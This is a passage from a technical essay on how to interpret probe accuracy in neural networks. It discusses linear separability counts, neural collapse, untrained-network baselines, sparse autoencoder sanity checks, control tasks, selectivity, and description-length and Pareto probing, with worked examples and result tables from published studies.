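2. If some separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones.
3. If none can, the new point has only one possible label, and the old labelling produces one.
4. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the first case applies to C(p, N − 1) labellings.

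This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and repeated use of the rule leads to

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

An adjustable threshold adds one weight to a probe, so N is the number of activations plus one. For four points in a plane, N = 3, and by the formula the probe can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it can't separate are "exactly one bit is on" and its opposite.

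When p is at most N, the sum equals 2^p, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. The mapping networks for the train drawings had 800 training images and about 10,500 activations. If those points are in general position, a linear probe could fit all 2^800 labellings, and a perfect fit to the training set would then give no information about the concept or the network.

A perfect fit to the training data doesn't determine the predictions on new images either. By the same theorem, the 800 training images and one new image are separable whichever label the new one gets, so some boundaries that fit the training data perfectly classify the new image as "yes" and others as "no". Cover calls such a point ambiguous. He found that with random labels, new points can remain ambiguous well after there are too many examples to guarantee a perfect fit. For a large number of examples, his formula implies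 that about one new point in nine is still ambiguous with ten examples per dimension. High accuracy on held-out images must therefore come from a real connection between activations and labels, together with the training method's tendency to choose some boundaries over others. That connection may still exist only because both are related to the main network's answer.

A perfect fit is much less likely to be due to chance when the probe uses few activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's selection procedure kept only four for "war train". A linear probe on four activations can produce about 34 billion labellings of 800 images, a negligible share of the 2^800 possible ones. The share would still be negligible if the procedure could choose any four of the 10,500 activations. Chance therefore can't explain a near-perfect score here, but the probe could still achieve one by using the main network's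 answer.

Real activations are often not in general position. A linear probe can then produce fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes, and the exact number is harder to find. In an extreme case, all the "yes" inputs share one set of activations and all the "no" inputs share another. However many examples there are, a probe can then produce only four labellings: all yes, all no, the network's answer and its opposite.

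### Neural collapse

Training pushes the last layer towards this extreme. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies essentially all its training images correctly. They trained three types of network on seven standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the large photograph set ImageNet, and recorded the last layer's activations throughout training. They found four changes that occurred together, and called them neural collapse.

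- The activations for each class gathered around that class's average, and the variation within a class shrank towards zero.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximally wide angles between them. For two classes, that means opposite sides of the centre.
- The weights for each class in the final classifier lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose average is nearest.

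Collapse makes the answer very easy for a probe to read, because the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. But it also erases the differences between inputs of the same class. If the A-or-B network collapsed completely, a probe could read only the answer, so a probe of any design would score 96.5% for A and 95% for B.

An easy task can also lower a probe's score. If a short rule is enough to solve the task, the network doesn't have to keep information the rule doesn't use, and late training removes much of that information from the last layer. For a concept unrelated to the answer, the score falls to the base rate. Probes failed to recover "has a wagon with an open roof" from any of the train networks, which fits this account, although nobody has checked whether those networks had collapsed. Experiments that vary the main task, such as those in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020),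 test more directly whether networks discard features they don't need.

The easy-task argument predicts high scores for only two kinds of concept. Concepts that the answer nearly determines should score well at any layer from which the probe can read the answer. Concepts that are easy to read from the input should score well at layers that still preserve the input. A high score for a concept of neither kind is much better evidence of structure.

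In practice, collapse is never complete. Papyan and colleagues report a trend towards zero variation, and a probe can give large weights to small differences, so it may need only a faint trace of a concept. They also measured the variation on training images, while researchers test probes on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the collapse does not carry over fully to test images. The results also concern only the last layer, and earlier layers may keep concepts that the last one has lost, which is a good reason to probe several.

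Collapse also happens on harder tasks. Papyan and colleagues found it on all seven collections, including ImageNet, where their networks classified only 50% to 64% of test images correctly at the end of training. On the handwritten digits, accuracy was above 99.5%. A misclassified image lies nearer to another class's average than to its own, so the ImageNet test images can't all have gathered around their own class averages, while nearly all the digit images might have. New images therefore probably lose more detail when the main task is easy, but test accuracy alone can't confirm this.

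### What "simple" means and how to measure it

People call a task simple for several reasons, and a task can be simple in one sense but not in another.

The length of a task's rule is a poor guide to the confound. Some tasks have short rules, such as "A or B", which uses two facts, or the rule for type A trains, which uses three facts about the wagons. Every row of the table at the start of this section has the same rule or a shorter one, but the best answer-only accuracy for A ranges from 100% down to the base rate.

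The main task can also be easy to compute from the raw input. A researcher can test this by training a linear classifier to predict the main task's labels from the pixels, then comparing its held-out accuracy with the base rate and the main network's accuracy. If the classifier is nearly as accurate as the network, the task needs little processing.

In bits, this is the usable information from the input to the main task's label when the predictors are linear. For a task with a numerical output, such as counting wagons, Xu and colleagues show that with a suitable linear family it equals the amount of variance that linear regression explains. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies usable information to datasets. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which compares the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label with and without the input. It is negative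 when the input makes the prediction worse. This version is useful when a task is easy on most inputs and hard on a few, since the concept under study may matter only for those few.

These measures depend on the form of the input as well as on the task. Shifting or tilting the drawings makes the pixels harder for a linear classifier to use but leaves the rule unchanged. Similarly, the two-bit tasks "both bits are on" and "exactly one bit is on" both have short rules, but a linear classifier solves the first perfectly and can extract no usable information about the second.

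The main network's accuracy is the easiest measure of task difficulty to obtain but the least informative, because it also depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. For instance, the three train networks were about equally accurate, but their probes needed very different numbers of activations.

The most relevant figure for a particular probe score is the accuracy that the answer alone allows. It depends on both the task and the concept, since the same task gives 96.5% for A and only the base rate for B. To calculate it, a researcher needs only the main network's answers and the concept labels for the test inputs. The researcher groups the inputs by answer, counts how many in each group have that group's more common value of the concept, adds up these counts and divides by the total number of inputs. None of the studies of the train drawings reports this number,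 although the 39 labels on every image would make it easy to calculate.

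## Comparisons with untrained networks and raw inputs

A researcher can measure how much of a probe's score is available without training the main network. The labelled examples, test set and probe design stay the same, and only what the probe receives changes. In a raw-input baseline, the probe receives the main network's input instead of its activations. In an untrained baseline, it receives activations from a network with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher trains a new probe for each comparison, because probe weights that suit one set of activations usually don't work on another.

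The two baselines can give very different scores. For the earlier concept "exactly one bit is on", a linear probe on the two bits gets at most three of the four possible inputs right. A layer of 50 units with random weights and thresholds, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative, almost certainly turns the four inputs into four linearly independent lists of activations. A linear probe can fit any labelling of four such points, so the score rises from 75% to 100% even though the layer is untrained. A researcher who used only the raw-input baseline would attribute to training a gain that comes from the architecture.

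Text needs a simple conversion into numbers before it can serve as a raw input. Belinkov notes that some researchers use fixed word embeddings. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses TF-IDF, a list of word counts that gives more weight to rarer words. In one of its tests, on moral distinctions between closely matched texts, a probe on a language model's activations must beat the TF-IDF score by at least 10 percentage points. This rule is demanding when the concept is hard to predict from words alone, and no probe can satisfy it when the TF-IDF score is above 90%.

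### What training adds to a score

Suppose a probe gets the following invented scores for one concept.

| What the probe receives | Accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base rate) | 70 | |
| Raw input | 90 | 20 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 94 | 4 |
| Activations of the trained network | 97 | 3 |

A probe on the trained network scores 27 points above the base rate. But it would gain 24 of those points even if the network were untrained, so training may account for only 3 points, or about 11% of the gain.

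An increase in accuracy from 94% to 97% is a real improvement because it halves the errors, but its size is uncertain. With separate test sets of 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8 points.

The baseline gives an estimate of how high a score to expect without any learned structure. This is the probability in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which researchers otherwise have to guess. Subtracting the baseline from the trained network's score doesn't show how that network computes its activations. Its layer may have discarded most of the raw input and computed the concept in some other way, in which case the 97% has little to do with whatever produced the 90%.

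### Trained and untrained language encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, obtained real scores very close to these invented ones. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it, on several tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting a word from the words before or after it). They left other LSTMs with their initial random weights. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict two properties of each word.

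The first property was the word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. The second was its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe how the word combines with the rest of the sentence. The simplest baseline ignored context and gave each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman also repeated the experiment twice, with only 10% and then only 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table shows results for the best layer of each network.

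| Property | Probe training data used (%) | Word's most common tag (%) | Untrained LSTM (%) | Best trained LSTM (%) | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100 | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 | 15.3 |
| Supertag | 100 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertag | 10 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
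| Supertag | 1 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network comes within a few points of the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging, but with 1% of the data it falls below the baseline that ignores context. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples can identify the surrounding words and memorise the tags that go with each combination. So they trained probes to identify neighbouring words from the activations, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. This is good evidence that the trained networks' lead in tagging doesn't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

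The measured gain therefore depends heavily on how many labels the probe is trained on, which has nothing to do with the main network. A researcher could correctly report that training the network raises a probe's part-of-speech score by 3 points or by 15. The 3-point gain describes what the probe can recover with many labels, and the 15-point gain describes how easily it can do so with few. Reporting scores for several amounts of labeled data avoids having to choose between these figures.

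Training can also lower a score. Some of the LSTMs learned to reproduce their input sentence almost perfectly. When probes were trained on all the data, the best of these LSTMs reached 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly less than the untrained network. With 1% of the data, these LSTMs did better than the untrained network, so they had learned something useful, but a comparison using only the full data would not have shown this.

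In most of the trained LSTMs, the first layer gave better part-of-speech scores than the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern, and Zhang and Bowman conclude that the architecture may be responsible. Such a difference between layers is therefore weaker evidence than commonly assumed that training puts grammar in the lower layer.

### Testing a score against many random networks

A single untrained network is an unreliable baseline, because another draw of random weights would give a somewhat different score. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test that uses many untrained networks. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested in the salmon's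 brain, so it found some that predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation of a neural network is also a statistical claim. They say researchers should test it against a null hypothesis, a specific account of what they would see if the claim were false.

1. Train the probe on the trained network's activations and record its held-out score, T.
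2. Randomise the network's weights B times, and train and score a new probe each time.
3. Count the random networks whose score is at least T, and call this number k.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the estimated probability of a score this high if the trained network were just another random one:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

If two of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold.

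One test compared BERT, a widely studied language model, with 100 versions of it that had random weights. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But at every layer, at least five of the 100 random versions matched the trained model, so the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% threshold. The probes received activations averaged over the whole text. Because a random network can respond consistently to each word, a probe can probably still learn from these averages that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random versions.

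In a third test, Méloux and colleagues used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the trained model's lead was about 25 times the typical variation among the random networks.

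A lead of that size is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but it improves the probe's predictions of location only modestly. When random networks all score nearly the same, even a tiny improvement gives a very small p-value. The test shows that training changed something, but judging how much requires looking at the gain in accuracy or explained variance.

The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether what those layers learned adds anything to the embeddings, while randomising everything tests the effect of all the training. Méloux and colleagues also list randomly rotating the activations as a possible null. A rotation mixes the units together but doesn't change the best score of a linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to match. Rotation is therefore useful for testing claims about individual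 units but not for testing a linear probe's accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts in a network without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the main network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. To check, they often have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. A high score on this test can lead readers to the same conclusion as a high probe score.

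Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. For each model they compared the trained version with three random ones:

- the model's actual initial weights, from before training;
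- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained word embeddings left in place.

Another control assigned new random numbers to each occurrence of a word, so the numbers did not even identify the word.

One study used AUROC to score 100 features from each autoencoder, comparing trained and random versions of the same models. In the largest model, the ROC curves for the two versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random version of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random networks.

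Heap and colleagues found that entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words, and is zero if the feature responds to only one. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, because many of their features responded to a single word. For example, the language model described one random-model feature that was active on "small" as covering adjectives of size. That description is easy to confirm when the only active word is "small", so the feature can score well without representing size in general. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many words and still matched their descriptions.

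The average score didn't show this difference because simple features raise it as much as abstract ones do. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing useful in trained models, and they tested only one family of models on one collection of text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the main network to test whether the features an autoencoder learns are any better than arbitrary ones. In experiments on two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When a probe could use only the single best feature for a concept, its accuracy was 0.69 with the partly random autoencoders and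 0.72 with ordinary ones. On a test of editing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

These figures make some of the random baselines look stronger than they are. The closest matches mostly come from the mildest version, which left a lot of room for learning because each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. With completely fixed directions, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on the editing test.

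Single-feature probes reached an accuracy of 0.70 in one setting even with completely fixed directions, the same as with learned ones. The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates a score in much the same way as picking the best of many probe designs.

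They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check the autoencoders' features directly. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. This is stronger evidence against relying on such scores than the comparison with random baselines, because the true features are known.

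### Random networks preserve much of their input

An obvious objection to untrained baselines is that a random network isn't an empty one. Suppose a layer multiplies the input x by a random matrix W that has an inverse. For any linear probe with weights w on the input, there is an equally good probe on the layer's output, because

$$(W^{-\top}w)\cdot(Wx) = w\cdot x.$$

A linear probe works as well on the output of such a layer as on its input, even if the weights are random. Real layers also apply a fixed non-linear function, which can destroy some information but can also make a concept easier to read, as with the two bits. Reservoir computing, a field that Zhang and Bowman mention, uses this effect by training only a classifier on top of a fixed random network. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input, and perhaps increase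 it.

When a probe succeeds on a random network, the concept is readable from that network's activations. A probe's score on a trained network therefore shows how readable the concept is, and only the gain over the random baseline is evidence about what training did. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about BERT. The layers that failed their test may contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

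The objection is partly right when the baseline is close to 100%. If a random network scores 98%, a trained network can score at most two points higher, even if it represents the concept very well, so a small gain is weak evidence that the trained network learned nothing. Researchers can address this by choosing a concept that is harder to read from the input or by giving the probe fewer labels.

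Board games offer concepts of this kind, because a list of moves doesn't directly show where the pieces stand. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A random baseline is informative for Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, for the same reason.

### When the gain comes from the answer

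When a concept is hard to read from the input, a probe can score much higher on the main network than on the raw input or untrained networks, but the gain may come entirely from the main network's answer. In the earlier A-or-B example, a probe for A scored 96.5% on a layer that held only the answer. Suppose A is so hard to read from the input that a probe scores 70%, the base rate, on the raw input and 71% on untrained networks. Training would then appear to have added 25.5 points, and none of 100 untrained networks would score close to 96.5%.

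If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on a random one, training made the difference. But random networks don't contain the right answer to the main task, so the higher score can't show whether the trained network represents anything besides that answer. The comparison also can't show whether this particular task was responsible, since training on another task with the same inputs might have produced the same gain.

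A researcher can deal with the first problem much as in conditional probing, by giving the baseline probe the trained network's answer along with the untrained network's activations. In the A-or-B example, that probe would score at least 96.5%, and the apparent gain would disappear. In the invented table at the start of this section, the trained network scored 97% and the untrained one 94%. If adding the answer raises the untrained score to 97%, the comparison gives no evidence that training made the concept more readable than the answer already did. If it raises the score only to 95%, two points remain for the trained network's other activations to explain.

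## Controls on what the probe itself can learn

Comparing trained and untrained networks changes the probe's inputs but not its labels. A researcher can also keep the activations and change the labels, which shows how much the probe can learn without help from the main network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a part-of-speech probe might just recognise each word from its activations and memorise its usual tag.

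### Control tasks and selectivity

Their main example uses English text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with the same frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets this tag, so "dog" might always be a preposition.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
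4. Measure its accuracy on sentences that played no part in training.
5. Subtract this from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The network being probed cannot have learned the random tags in advance. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and remembering its tag, which works on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The test is of little use without that overlap, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues about its own character-counting probes, whose training and test sets share no words.

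Hewitt and Liang applied the test to the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Units per hidden layer | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer | 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

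The five probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ by up to 22 points on the random ones. The large probes could have reached 97% mostly by memorising words, and their accuracy on the real tags does not show this. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and raises selectivity by more than 11. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the large ones.

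Weak probes are less attractive when the concept is harder. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word always has the same target, which is either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 points but was only 89.0% accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the more powerful probe in such a case.

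### Comparing layers by selectivity

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives better part-of-speech scores than its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes reproduced this, but selectivity reversed the order. (The scores on random tags for the untrained network and the second layer follow from the other two columns.)

| Activations | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
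|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score better because it is closer to the word embeddings. This would make words easier to identify, and knowing the word helps a probe guess its part of speech. The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must rely on information other than word identity, and that the network learned this information in training.

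The second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better than the first layer does. Its accuracy on the real tags is 0.6 points lower, and its selectivity is higher only because its accuracy on the random tags is 6 points lower. A layer could improve its selectivity just by losing information about which word it is processing. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says that the result "merely reopens the question" of why the first layer scores better.

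### The case for powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information I(h; c) between the activations and the concept. Let H_g(c | h) be the average penalty, in bits, of a probe g. No probe can do better than the true remaining uncertainty, so

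$$I(h; c) \ge H(c) - H_g(c \mid h).$$

A better probe gives an estimate closer to the true value, so using a weaker one only makes the estimate worse. On this view, the activations encoding the concept and the probe learning it are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which has happened.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks penalise memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. They add that giving each word one random tag removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. Hewitt and Liang found that a deeper probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, and took this as a sign that less selective probes may misrepresent the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the deeper probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler one is more likely to mislead.

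Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they change the activations instead of the labels. Their "control function" replaces each word's activations with a representation that ignores context, such as a fixed embedding. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. Fixed embeddings called fastText reduce it to 0.39 bits, and a multilingual version of BERT reduces it to 0.23. BERT's gain over the baseline is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. They conclude that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative test, because the word alone usually determines its part of speech.

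In the other six languages, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain can't be negative if BERT's activations identify the word, as they do in theory. The probes must therefore have missed some of the information, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. So this measure also depends on how easily a probe can learn a concept. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Usable information is one candidate.

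Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the probe's penalty into three parts:

$$H_g(c \mid h) = H(c) - I(h; c) + D_g.$$

Here D_g is the extra penalty the probe incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. For a given concept, the penalty can be low because the activations are informative (high I(h; c)) or because the probe has learned the task well (low D_g). They also show that selectivity, if measured in penalties instead of accuracy, has nearly the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' gain. Both errors depend on the difference between D_g for the real probe and for the control probe, and no one can measure either term directly.

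The experiments support this equivalence less well than Zhu and Rudzicz claim. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion and report that the results "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They consider this good because the accuracy and penalty versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. A more natural conclusion is that probe rankings depend heavily on both the control and how it is scored.

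Neither side of this dispute deals with easy main tasks. If a layer contains the main network's answer and the answer nearly determines the concept, I(h; c) is high. Pimentel and colleagues would count this as information in the activations, and so would Hewitt and Liang, because the probe did not have to memorise anything.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a score as well as the score itself. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. One version of this measure is called the online code.

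1. The sender and receiver agree on a probe design and a training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the next, larger block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

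If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(c_{t_i+1}, \dots, c_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1}, \dots, h_{t_{i+1}}\right).$$

The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need.

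Description length can give the right result when accuracy gives the wrong one. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, as if the embeddings represented random tags better than grammar. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. On ELMo's first layer, the variational code reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

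Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's later layers with random ones, keeping the trained word embeddings. The online code for parts of speech took 462 kilobits from the embeddings alone, 294 from the first random layer and 192 from the first trained layer. The trained layer's advantage over the random one is much clearer in code length than in accuracy, where it leads by 97.8% to 95.7%. But the random layer provides 62% of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings (168 of 270 kilobits). A short code therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as a high accuracy does.

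### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that researchers shouldn't choose probes by accuracy or simplicity alone. The most accurate probe mainly shows what someone could predict from the original sentence. The simplest probes do best with a "one-hot" code, which only marks which word is present, so judging by simplicity alone would rank that code above BERT as a representation of language.

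They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier summarises how well a set of activations does across all levels of complexity. One of their measures of complexity is a probe design's training accuracy after they shuffle the labels, which shows how much it can memorise. The table gives the areas for English using this measure.

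| What the probe receives | Part of speech | Type of grammatical link between two words | Full sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random list of numbers for each word | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot code | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

For parts of speech, BERT is only 0.04 ahead of fastText and 0.09 ahead of random numbers. One reason is that the task requires little more than looking up each word. Giving each word its most common tag from the training text is 86% accurate in English and between 72% and 87% accurate across five languages. When the probe has to predict the structure of the whole sentence, BERT's lead over fastText grows to 0.17. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that "toyish" tasks hide real differences and that researchers should use harder ones. In Marathi, however, BERT remained slightly behind fastText on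 the harder task, at 0.25 against 0.27.

The paper uses "task" to mean what the probe has to predict. It did not change the training tasks of BERT and fastText, so its result concerns easy concepts. The result is good evidence that an easy concept can make very different activations look alike, but it doesn't show what happens when the main network's task is easy.

### How easy concepts and easy tasks affect these controls

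*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. The earlier pictures of red and blue shapes show why this is too strong. Suppose there are 5,000 different pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, each pixel with three colour values. The test set contains the same pictures with slight noise, so a probe can use any labels it has memorised. A linear probe on the raw pixels predicts "red" with 98% accuracy. For the control task, the researcher labels each picture by tossing a coin. The probe has only 301 adjustable numbers, far too few to fit 5,000 coin tosses, so it might score 60%. Its selectivity is then 38 points, even though there is no main network.

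The probe is selective because colour is easy for it to learn and random labels are hard. Its selectivity rules out memorisation, but the 98% score still isn't evidence of learned structure. The blog post makes a similar point about raw inputs, arguing that a camera hasn't learned to classify images just because a network can learn to classify its photographs. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM is a real example, with a selectivity of 20.6 points compared with 26.0 for ELMo's first layer.

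An easy main task can have the same effect. In the A-or-B example, the last layer holds only the network's answer, and a probe for A scores 96.5%. Suppose the control task gives each input a random label, with "yes" as common as A is. The layer has only two possible states, so the probe can't memorise individual inputs and scores 70%, the base rate. Its selectivity is 26.5 points out of a possible 30. The layer also does well on description length. Sending 10,000 labels for A takes about 8,800 bits without the layer and about 1,600 with it, plus a small number of bits to learn how often each answer goes with A. Pareto probing would favour the layer too, because the probe is about as simple as a probe can be.

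In such cases, selectivity may add nothing to a comparison with the base rate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small networks on formal tasks such as parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even). On parity, its real probes scored at least 99.97% and its control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% base rate, so subtracting the control score is nearly the same as subtracting the base rate.

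Hard concepts can have low selectivity even when a network is learning them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that selectivity for two properties of sentence structure rose steadily during training but stayed negative throughout, because the probes could identify words more easily than they could read either property. A ranking of concepts by selectivity may therefore put the easiest ones first.

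Selectivity can detect some kinds of easiness. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), one task was to name an object's colour, with about eight possible answers. A probe counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses, so it could do well just by learning the list of colours. Probes with a hidden layer scored at least 82% on all six language models, but the control probes did as well or better, so the paper rejected all six results.

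A control task can also test a particular alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed internal states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe might do this from the position alone, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The control probe can still learn how often states at each position succeed, but not which ones do. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases.

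The same method can control for the main network's answer. The researcher shuffles the concept labels among inputs that received the same answer, then trains the control probe on the shuffled labels. In the A-or-B example, 3,000 of the 3,350 inputs that received a "yes" still have the label A, so the control probe also scores 96.5% and selectivity drops to zero. A control that assigns labels at random, independently of the answer, can't reveal this problem.

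### The smallest sufficient probe

When probes for many concepts score close to 100%, researchers can still compare the concepts by how large a probe each one needs. For each concept, they could report the smallest probe that scores within, say, one percentage point of the best. Size could mean the number of activations the probe reads or the number of hidden units. For parts of speech in ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that a probe with 10 hidden units is large enough, and so is a linear probe.

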